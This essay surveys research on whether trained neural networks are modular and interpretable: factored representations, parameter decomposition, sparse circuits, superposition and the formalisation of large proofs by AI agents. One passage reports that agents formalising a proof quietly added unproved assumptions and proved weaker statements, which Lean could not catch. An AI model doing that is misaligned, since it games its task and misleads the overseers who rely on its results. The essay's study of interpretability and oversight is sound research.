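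For each measurement, researchers could train one predictor without restrictions and another made of small modules that exchange only a few bits. Both should have the same data and computing power, and the second should learn its own division into modules. If the world is modular, the second predictor should do about as well as the first even where people have no good theory. If only the part people understand is modular, it should do about as well where people have successful theories and worse elsewhere. Repeating the comparison at different levels of accuracy would show whether modules work as well for precise predictions as for rough ones.

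A good result for the modular predictor would be more informative than a bad one, because training can miss modules that exist, as it did in the picture-drawing networks that Do and colleagues studied. The researchers would therefore also need to test their method on artificial worlds with known parts, to measure how often it finds them. Zhou and colleagues knew the parts of their target functions, and their experiments suggest that such a comparison can work on a small scale.

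## What has been found inside trained predictors

A network that predicts a modular world need not be modular itself, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether training produces modular ones. This is easiest with artificial worlds, where the researchers know the parts because they built them.

### Five hidden processes

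In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) made such a world out of five small random processes. Each has a hidden state and emits one of three or four symbols at every step. The researchers gave each of the 432 possible combinations of five symbols its own number and trained a transformer to predict the next number in the sequence. Nothing in the data indicates that 347, for example, stands for five separate symbols.

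To predict well, the network has to track how likely each hidden state is, given the sequence so far. For a process with three hidden states, two probabilities are enough, because the third follows from them. Two of the five processes have a more abstract kind of state, but it also takes two numbers. A joint representation holds a probability for each of the 3^5, or 243, combinations of the five processes' states, which takes 242 numbers. A factored representation tracks each process in its own subspace, a set of directions in the network's internal activity, and takes only 10 numbers in total. With 20 processes, the joint representation would take about 3.5 billion numbers and the factored one 40.

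In the main experiment, each layer passed a list of 120 numbers to the next. Accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in these lists took about 100 independent directions before training and 11 after. A joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with lists of 480 numbers had room for all 242 dimensions of a joint representation and gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the factoring.

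A network could use few dimensions and still mix all five processes in each direction, so Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time and recorded which directions responded. The five sets of directions had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they hardly overlapped. The network already separated the symbols in its first step, where it looks up a list of numbers for each token.

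### When factoring loses information

A factored representation keeps all the useful information only if the processes are conditionally independent given the sequence so far. This means that, once the sequence is known, learning the state of one process gives no more information about the others, so the probability of any combination of states is the product of their separate probabilities. This is like the mediation condition for natural latents, with the sequence so far in place of the latent variable.

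The processes may influence each other, as long as the influence passes through the symbols the network observes. In one experiment, each process in a chain depended on the outputs of those before it, and the network still learned to factor them.

Noise can break this condition. Suppose two switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and a report arrives that both are on. Half of all reports are true, and the other half are picked at random from the four possible combinations. The chance that both switches are on is then 5/8, and each of the other three combinations has a chance of 1/8. Each switch on its own has a 3/4 chance of being on, but multiplying these gives 9/16 for both, which is too low. If the second switch turns out to be on, the report was probably genuine, so the chance for the first should rise to 5/6. An observer who stored only the two separate chances would leave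 it at 3/4. Those two chances would be enough if each switch had its own report, with independent errors.

Shai and colleagues created the same problem by replacing some of the numbers in the sequence with random ones. At every noise level they tried, the network settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it gradually spread into further dimensions and its predictions improved. So for part of the training, the networks used a factored representation even though a joint one would have been more accurate.

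This is good evidence that training favours separate parts, at least in small networks and nearly separable worlds. It also supports the earlier concern about fine-grained prediction, since the noisier networks gained their last bit of accuracy by becoming less modular.

### Parts that interact

The parts of most real systems react to each other continuously. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. It proves that if the data include all these exchanges and the agents' states start out independent, an ideal observer can keep tracking each agent separately.

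One experiment compared factored and joint representations in transformers trained on a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent passes symbols to the next. For five agents, a factored representation has at most 40 dimensions and a joint one at most 59,048. Most of the variation falls in far fewer dimensions, but a joint representation would still need 124 to capture 95 per cent of it. With three or more agents, the trained transformers came within one dimension of the factored prediction.

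In a separate experiment with two agents, the researchers replaced the network's activity in the subspace that tracked one agent with the corresponding activity from another sequence. The network's output moved about 98 per cent of the way to what an ideal observer with the altered belief would predict, so the network was using these subspaces to make its predictions. The intervention worked less well for some other processes.

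The result depends on what the network can observe. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the ideal observer of one process needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it could no longer treat the agents separately. The trained networks went from 16 dimensions to 27 on average, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Text also omits much of what produced it. A news report contains a minister's statement but not the phone calls that led to it. Even if the world consists of separable parts, the best predictor of an incomplete record may have to mix them.

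The researchers also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in feedback. Like the theorem that every fast program consists of small steps, this result shows that a division exists but not that it is useful. The division saves dimensions only if the agents are simple.

### Splitting the weights

These experiments examine what information a network tracks, not how its weights compute it. Parameter decomposition studies the weights by splitting them into a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed to process any one input.

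Early versions of the method worked on toy networks. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then tried it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two components in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the link from golf to Woods seems to be stored elsewhere.

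Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed almost a whole language model, leaving out only the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside those tables. Each of its 24 weight matrices becomes a sum

W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + ... + a small remainder.

Each term is a component. It measures how far the input points in the direction v and writes a proportional amount in the direction u. If the input has nothing in the direction v, the component does nothing. The researchers trained the components to meet four requirements:

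- They add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any one input.
- The ones that matter produce the right output whatever combination of the others someone switches off, fully or partly.
- Each is as simple as possible.

The third requirement rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for every training text, each giving the right output when it is the only one switched on, and would not explain how the network works. Its components would interfere with one another when several were on together, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues had an adversary search for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant components.

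The method had room for 38,912 components but used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, mattered for any one token. Each component consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so together they contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they replace. The decomposition therefore doesn't make the network much shorter to describe, if at all. But the 205 components that matter for a token contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, which is under 3 per cent of the number of weights. As in the cookbook example, the network can stay just as complex while each use involves only a small part of it.

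The components reproduce the original model only roughly. The table shows their loss and the share of its training computation that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important components, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
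| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the important components on raises the loss by less than a tenth, but the reduced model predicts no better than the original did after an eighth of its training. Late in training, small gains take a lot of computation, so an explanation that leaves out a little of the model's accuracy can leave out most of what that computation achieved.

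The adversary exposed a more serious weakness. The researchers measured the divergence between the outputs of the original and the altered model, which is zero if they agree. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components, it was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25, which means the output was useless. So some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, since an adversary can add up tiny disturbances that would never occur together in practice, but they have no rule for how much resistance is enough.

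Some evidence suggests that the components belong to the network and are not just products of the method. When the researchers varied the maximum number of components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the count used in this test. With two older methods, the number in use grew roughly in line with the maximum. Many components also have a recognisable role. For example, one is active on the word "it" and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "or".

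Some roles span several of the units that engineers designed. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers have often studied them one at a time. In this model, a single pair of components makes several heads in one layer attend to the previous token, so dividing the layer by heads would split that one role among them.

### An edit by hand, and which description should be short

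If the components are real modules, it should be possible to change one without affecting anything else. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a component that helps the model complete emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes in so that the model would tend to put an "o" after the colon, making a surprised face. The edit worked and needed no training examples.

They compared it with LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by adding a small adjustment to its weights. Trained on ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they chose this case because a few components seemed to deal only with emoticons. So the edit shows that someone can change at least one part of the model without much effect on the rest, but not that this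 is typical.

Many interpretability methods look for a short description of the network's activity on each input. Parameter decomposition looks for a short description of the weights that matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues regard both as substitutes for what they want, a short description of the computation itself. A component can consist of few numbers and still take part in a complicated calculation, because the network's neurons combine the outputs of many components nonlinearly. The researchers have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

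The short program for the chess table posed a similar problem. Minimum description length doesn't determine which parts to look for until someone decides what to describe.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can make a network easier to interpret while training it, rather than only analyzing it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of the weights to zero during training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

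The networks learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail. What remained, which they call a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary, dense network with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

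The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the position where the closing mark belongs. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the network in total, so this part is close to a module in Simon's sense. A circuit that counts brackets is less isolated, since its main channels have 283 connections.

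The bracket circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this error, as did dense networks of similar ability. The circuit meets the definition of interpretable used here because the explanation let people predict behaviour they had not yet seen.

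*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, extends this to single weights. It reports explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for those in dense models. Even a weight with a clear role in one circuit can do something different in another.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of comparable ability. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the researchers have had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such networks will ever match the most capable models.

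These figures don't measure how much extra compute modularity itself requires. Some of the extra compute is due to the training method, which leaves many neurons unused, and to software that gains little from weights being zero. Sparsity is also different from modularity, since a network can have few connections without having good modules, or good modules with many connections inside each. The experiments do show that training can produce much clearer circuits when it rewards sparse connections, and that ordinary training leaves a lot of tangling that the tasks don't require.

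### More features than neurons

One likely cause of the tangling is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so several features share the same neurons. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as whether a text is in French.

Two neurons can represent three features, for example. Their activity can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet, with the three features assigned directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the point lies in its direction, and a reader can tell which it is. If all three are present equally, they cancel out and the point is at the centre, just as it is when no feature is present. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the features interfere only slightly.

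Features can be separable even when a network stores them in superposition. Gao and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a dense network approximates a much larger, sparse one in which each feature has its own neuron. But someone who studies the dense network's neurons one at a time will find that each responds to a mix of unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders try to undo this. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) explains, they learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild the network's activity x on each input from a few of them:

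x ≈ x0 + f1d1 + f2d2 + ...

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Many of the directions have a recognisable meaning, but the sum only approximates the model's activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, on a set of test prompts, such dictionaries missed 6 per cent of the variation in a language model's activity after the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22.

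Even a very low share of unexplained variation can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) point out that in some models up to 99.9 per cent of the variation lies along a single direction, so a dictionary that reproduced only that direction would seem almost perfect. They report one that accounted for 99.96 per cent of the total variation but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction. The dictionaries also changed between training runs. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important in one run had no match in another.

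Much of this instability came from the method. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the share of the top 50 features that appeared in both runs rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models. The correction also reduced the error in the rest of the activity by up to a third.

The unexplained part may still be structured. A dictionary of this kind assumes that features are single directions that are usually inactive. The subspaces that Shai and colleagues found are planes, and the network uses all of them on every token. A dictionary would have to cut each plane into many narrow slices or leave some of it out. Some of the unexplained part could be separate parts that don't fit the dictionary's assumptions, and some could be real tangling, but the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

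### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same architecture and draw practically the same picture of a skull. One was bred in Picbreeder, the source of the networks that Do and colleagues studied. The researchers trained the other from random weights to copy the picture, using stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and is also the basis for training language models.

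Because these networks work pixel by pixel, one can draw each neuron's response as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right halves of the pictures match from an early layer on, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 different internal pictures. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves don't match until the final output.

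The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, every change only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate pieces of the network do the same job in different places, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

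The trained network could contain the same neat parts as the bred one, but spread over many neurons, as in superposition. The researchers tested this by looking at combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still produced meaningful variations of a skull, while the trained one still produced distortions. These results make hidden neat parts less likely, though a method such as parameter decomposition might find order that these tests did not reveal.

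Both networks compute practically the same function, so any measure that depends only on what a network computes must give them nearly the same score. Yet one has parts that people can recognise and adjust, and the other apparently doesn't. The complexity of the function therefore can't determine whether a network is modular. Low complexity doesn't guarantee modularity either, since this function is simple enough for a small network with 24 internal pictures, and training still produced a network with a tangled structure.

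The complexity of the weights is a separate matter. The trained network may need a longer description because it does the same job several times over, but tangling can add very little length, as the earlier example of obfuscated code shows. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that the complexity of a network's weights falls as the network learns and rises when it starts to memorise chance details in the training data. Their estimate is a single total, so it doesn't show how the remaining structure is arranged.

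*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference as appearing only under intervention. Two networks can give the same outputs on every tested input and still behave differently when someone changes their internals. This matters in practice for interpretability because people want to repair and adjust models as well as predict them.

It is unclear how far the skull result applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it used different mechanisms to count different things, though one pair of questions is weak evidence. Later models make fewer such mistakes, which could mean either that they are better organized internally or that they have learned enough separate methods to handle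 the cases that earlier models got wrong.

The training data offer one reason why this network turned out so differently from those of Shai and colleagues. The five processes in their artificial world varied independently over a huge number of sequences, which gave plenty of evidence that they were separate. The skull network learned from a single still picture, so nothing in its data indicated that the mouth was separate from the eyes. Language models learn from text in which most things do vary, which should help. But the trained skull network didn't use the skull's symmetry until the last step, even though that symmetry was plainly visible in the data.

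### Larger models

GPT-3, now an old model, is about 2,600 times as large as the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The other experiments that found clear modules also used small networks, most of them trained on artificial data or simple code. Some experiments now use larger models, but they test much less.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave long sequences of letters from artificial random processes to six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. They could read the probabilities of each process's hidden states from the models' activity, and changing that activity along the corresponding directions affected the predictions as expected. Large models trained on ordinary text therefore track hidden states much as the small networks do. But each sequence came from a single process, so the experiment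 didn't test whether the models keep several processes separate.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) tested this with two variables in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They examined ten language models of up to seven billion parameters to see whether each tracks how many sentences have passed since the last language switch and since the last topic switch.

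Both counts could be read from the models' activity, though the topic count was much fainter. Removing the directions for the language count destroyed 84 per cent of the language signal, while removing those for the topic count destroyed only 1.6 per cent of it. The topic signal lost 57 per cent when the topic directions were removed and 2.8 per cent when the language directions were removed. The separation was only approximate, because the two sets of directions were not at right angles and each contained some information about the other count. The pattern was similar in models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no clear trend towards tidier or messier representations as the models grew.

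The researchers also shifted the models' activity so that the language count would read 2 instead of 1. Shifts of this kind changed the reading as intended in 94 per cent of cases. But this one had no consistent effect on whether the models predicted English or German next, even though their predictions did depend on the position in the schedule. The models may use other directions for that prediction, or the shift may have been the wrong kind of change. Finding a separate variable inside a large model doesn't show that the model's output depends on it.

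## What can be understood of a model too large to hold in mind

Suppose researchers divided a large predictor into 10,000 modules and could read every one. Nobody could hold all 10,000 in mind, so how much people could learn would depend on what they wanted to know. They might want to answer one question, such as why the predictor gave a certain patient a high risk of stroke, to understand all of it, or to show that something is absent from all of it, such as any use of a patient's religion.

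### What each task costs

Suppose it takes a day to understand a module and ten minutes to work out how two modules affect each other. If the stroke prediction used 12 modules, explaining it would take 12 days for the modules and 11 hours for their 66 pairs. It would take just as long in a predictor with ten million modules, provided that someone could find the right 12. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 2 per cent of the components mattered for a typical token.

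Understanding all the predictor's modules would take one person 10,000 working days, or 40 years. Understanding the pairs would take far longer, because there are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million. If the modules form 100 groups of 100, and the groups interact only as wholes, there are 4,950 pairs of modules within each group and 4,950 pairs of groups, or about 500,000 pairs in all. Grouping by tens at every level reduces the number further.

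| Arrangement of 10,000 modules | Pairs to check | Years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Any two may interact | 49,995,000 | 4,166 |
| 100 groups of 100 | 499,950 | 42 |
| Groups of ten at every level | 49,995 | 4 |

With 100 groups, a team of about 80 people could study the whole predictor in a year. No one on the team would understand all of it, and each person would rely on colleagues' summaries of the other groups.

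The saving depends on the claim that in each of the 49.5 million pairs of modules from different groups, neither module directly affects the other. Sometimes the design guarantees this. For example, an operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, so an engineer can check that barrier instead of testing every pair. Without a barrier, someone has to test the pairs or assume the grouping is correct.

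It is hard to show that something is absent from a model, because reading a sample of its modules isn't enough. Someone who reads 400 modules chosen at random can estimate what share of them deal with medicine to within about five percentage points. But if one module out of 10,000 contains something harmful, someone who reads 5,000 has only a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and would have to read 9,900 to raise that to 99 per cent.

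Someone who reads every module separately may still miss information stored across them. A programmer could hide a password by storing a random string in one module and, in another, a record of where the password differs from that string. Each string on its own is random, so the password can be recovered only by combining the two.

Modularity makes it easy to prove that a system never does something when everything relevant has to pass through one module. If all of a bank's payments go through a single module, proving that this module refuses payments above a limit proves that the whole system does. A filter on a language model's output can block a forbidden word in the same way, but it can't block lies, because they consist of ordinary words.

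### A proof of 15,000 pages

The classification of finite simple groups is an example from mathematics of a modular object too large for one person to hold in mind. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. One can combine any two of them and undo any one. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which don't break down any further. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The hardest part is proving that no others exist.

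According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff took 24 days to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, or about 2,900 for each original page, partly because checking a proof in Lean requires the steps that mathematicians leave out.

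*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports 2.05 million declarations, mostly definitions and proved statements. The average declaration is 21 lines long. A later proof needs only the statement of an earlier theorem, not its proof, so the statements serve as interfaces between modules.

Anthropic's AI agents worked in the same way on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Members of DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build the project's platform, which arranges mathematical statements in a tree linked by proofs so that people and agents can work on different parts at once.

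Two errors in the published classification show what a good interface does. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) describes a key theorem that is true although its proof was wrong. According to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, 2026), the 1986 proof assumed that a certain operation never leads out of a particular family of groups, and the agents found a case where it does. They proved the theorem another way, so the results that relied on it did not have to change.

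The other error was in a lemma's statement that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a group for which one of them is 1 when it should have been 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality corrected the lemma, but later arguments had used the equality, so the team had to widen an earlier part of the proof and rework the affected cases. Unlike an error inside a module, which can stay there, an error in an interface such as this lemma's statement spreads to everything that uses it.

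The agents also made mistakes that Lean couldn't detect. Early in the project they sometimes added an unproved assumption to a statement and then proved the weaker version. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge will carry a heavy lorry on the assumption that its piers are strong enough. Every step was valid, but Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. On 13 October the agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. Progress resumed after the staff split the remaining problems into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the required result.

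### Checking and understanding

A person who relies on a Lean proof has to trust very little of it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, checks the logic, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. In November 2026 these checkers confirmed a proof, about 17 million lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

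The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any such proof: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* applies them to this one. Only the first needs a mathematician's judgement, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, given the definitions in Lean's standard library. One checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes.

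So people can be certain of an absence in something that none of them has read, but they can't do anything else with the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. He could do this because he understood it. Half a page is enough only for readers who already know the field, so the summary's length measures the argument's complexity given what experts know.

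Understanding also shows which steps matter and which are routine. After the classification project was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem that doesn't need the new result the agents had proved. Even experts can accept a proof without fully understanding it. Five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles, after checking that its formal version matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

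Trained predictors are much harder to check than proofs. Every theorem in the classification has an exact statement, while a component of a neural network has only its numbers and whatever description someone gives it. Nobody knows how to write "this model never deceives its users" as a formal statement. Security engineers have a rule of thumb that people should restrict how they build a system rather than build it freely and secure it afterwards. The Lean proof follows this rule because it could use only steps that the kernel can check, but ordinary training imposes no comparable restriction.

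### Parts without labels

Byrnes thinks that a billion unlabelled parts would be inscrutable in any format. In a discussion on LessWrong, Byrnes compared an image classifier of 100 million weights with one written in five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be easier to read, but not hugely so.

In the 2023 post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn agrees that the format isn't the problem. 1a3orn argues that language models are hard to read because they learn from everything people write about, so any other model that predicted text equally well would also be hard to read at first. But 1a3orn is more hopeful than Byrnes and compares the situation to astronomy around 1600, when Tycho Brahe's enormous tables looked hopeless until Kepler found the laws behind them. The comparison works for the parts of a model that follow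 a short rule, but not for facts with no rule behind them, such as the street names of Lyon.

Others reply to Byrnes that people already use large models that nobody fully understands. The game engine Unity simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light, and GLEAMviz simulates the worldwide spread of epidemics. Engineers repair and extend such software even though each knows only part of it. The obvious objection is that people wrote this software for other people to read. Its functions have names and manuals, and an engineer who gets stuck can often ask the author.

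Labelling a list of parts can take more information than the list contains. In the table of a million founding years, the years contain 10 million bits. If someone replaced every town's name with an arbitrary code and lost the key, the rows would be as separate as before, but the table would be useless. Restoring the names would take about 18.5 million bits, the information needed to specify the order of a million items.

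Unlike such a list, a trained network is something people can run. If someone could still type "Lyon" into the table's search box and see which row responded, they would soon recover that row's label. Researchers label the parts of a network in the same way, by observing which inputs activate each part and what changes when they switch it off. Byrnes's objection then becomes one about labour, since labelling a billion parts at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 years of work.

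Some parts may also have no good label. Byrnes asks what English words could describe the hunches that Edward Witten uses in mathematics, or that Martin Luther King used in writing a speech. A part that detects a promising line of proof might have no familiar name, unlike one that detects French text.

The example of large software best supports the claim that people can answer specific questions about a system too large to hold in mind, since repairing software mostly involves answering such questions. It gives little reason to think they can establish that something is absent, such as a security flaw. In 2012, a programmer's mistake in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, allowed attackers to read private data from servers' memory. The source code was public and labelled, but nobody reported the mistake, now known as Heartbleed, until 2014.

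### Letting AI systems write the labels

AI systems can label the parts of a large model quickly, but this helps only if the labels are accurate. In an early large test in 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, based on passages that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the highest-scoring descriptions and found that even these had high error rates.

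Those figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do, because GPT-4 is now old and single neurons are a poor unit to describe. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description could fit them. Components from a better decomposition should be easier to label.

Whichever component is chosen, its label can look perfect if it is checked only on tokens where the component is active. Suppose a component is active on 100 of a million tokens, and its label fits all 100 but also fits 900 tokens on which the component is inactive. The label is then wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts activity. A fair test must include tokens where the label predicts activity but the component is inactive.

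Small error rates also add up. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, predicting a token depended on 205 components on average. If each component's label independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 205 are right is only 13 per cent. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per label, it rises to 81 per cent. These figures are pessimistic, because many wrong labels would do no harm, but labels accurate enough for describing single components may still be too unreliable for explaining a whole prediction.

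The classification project had the same quality-control problem, but Lean could at least reject every invalid step. No equivalent check exists for component labels. If an AI system describes a component correctly on ordinary text but misses what it does on rare text, it has made much the same mistake as the agents that added an assumption to a theorem, and finding the mistake takes further experiments.

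### Reading the goals and not the knowledge

Perhaps people don't need to read most of a model. Some researchers would accept an unreadable store of knowledge if they could read what the system uses it for. They have in mind something like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which predicts the world by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The predictions are separate from the reward, so one could in principle replace the reward and leave the predictions alone. Similarly, a person who can't foresee the next move of the program behind the table of perfect chess moves still knows that it will play to win.

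One LessWrong commenter objects that language models don't have this form. According to the commenter, early theorists assumed that a system's decision-making would be separable from its knowledge, much shorter to describe, and ever closer to an ideal rule as the system improved. In a language model, one network both stores the knowledge and makes the decisions, and it learns concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis" the same way it learns about tires. The commenter concludes that nobody can extract the decision-making and attach it to other knowledge.

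No engineer gave language models a separate place for goals, but experiments could test whether training creates one. The experiments described so far don't answer this question, because they found separate representations of random processes and of positions in a document, which are knowledge rather than goals.

Even if we could read a system's goal, what the system did would still depend on its knowledge. "Keep people safe" is only three words, but how a system acts on it depends on what it counts as a person and as safe, and those concepts are in the knowledge that nobody has read. Beliefs can also change what a goal leads to. A system that wants only to make paperclips might believe that it lives in a simulation whose operators will make paperclips if it does them a favour. Its behaviour would then look nothing like paperclip-making.

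Modularity would make a model's goal easier to understand. If the goal refers to 50 concepts, people could study those and whatever they depend on, rather than all of the model's billion parts. But they would also have to rule out a second goal elsewhere in the model.

### How much an explanation recovers

People on both sides could agree to measure how much of a model's predictive performance an explanation of a given length can recover. Another LessWrong commenter illustrates this with a 100-billion-parameter model that has a loss of 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A hypothetical 300-kilobyte manual, about as long as a short novel, explains how to get the loss down to 2.5. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would be about 670,000 times as long as the manual.

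Nobody has written such a manual, and its result could be interpreted in different ways. Compared with guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats, the manual would recover 94 per cent of the model's improvement. But the last part of the improvement is the hardest to achieve, as the reduced version of Bushnaq and colleagues' model showed. Plotting performance against the manual's length would be more informative. If Byrnes is right, the curve should soon flatten, with each further page adding only the few facts printed on it. If general principles account for most of the model's performance, a short manual should perform nearly as well as the model.

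The manual's length should be measured relative to what its reader already knows. For a reader with an atlas, a line such as "the model knows every capital city" replaces hundreds of facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand, so a zipped file doesn't qualify.

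Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the idea into a score based on the two-part code:

length of the explanation + length of the corrections that make it match the model.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 70 per cent of a million yes-or-no questions. The formula for H(r) gives the length of the corrections.

| Explanation | Length (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
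|---|---|---|---|
| "It always answers yes" | 100 | 881,000 | 881,000 |
| Rules that are right 95% of the time | 50,000 | 286,000 | 336,000 |
| Rules that are always right | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |

The rules that are right 95 per cent of the time have the lowest total, but they are no use to someone who needs 99 per cent. Gauderis and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum accuracy, then look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the total. This is possible because researchers have the model itself and can measure every error exactly, whereas a scientist who fits a theory to noisy data can't tell which errors are noise.

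On this view, an explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct approximately what each component does, as well as match the model's answers. If matching the answers were enough, someone could explain the tangled skull network by describing the tidy one, since both draw the same picture. That explanation would predict every pixel but would be wrong about what happens when someone changes a weight. The requirement also excludes empty descriptions, such as calling a component "a mathematical function".

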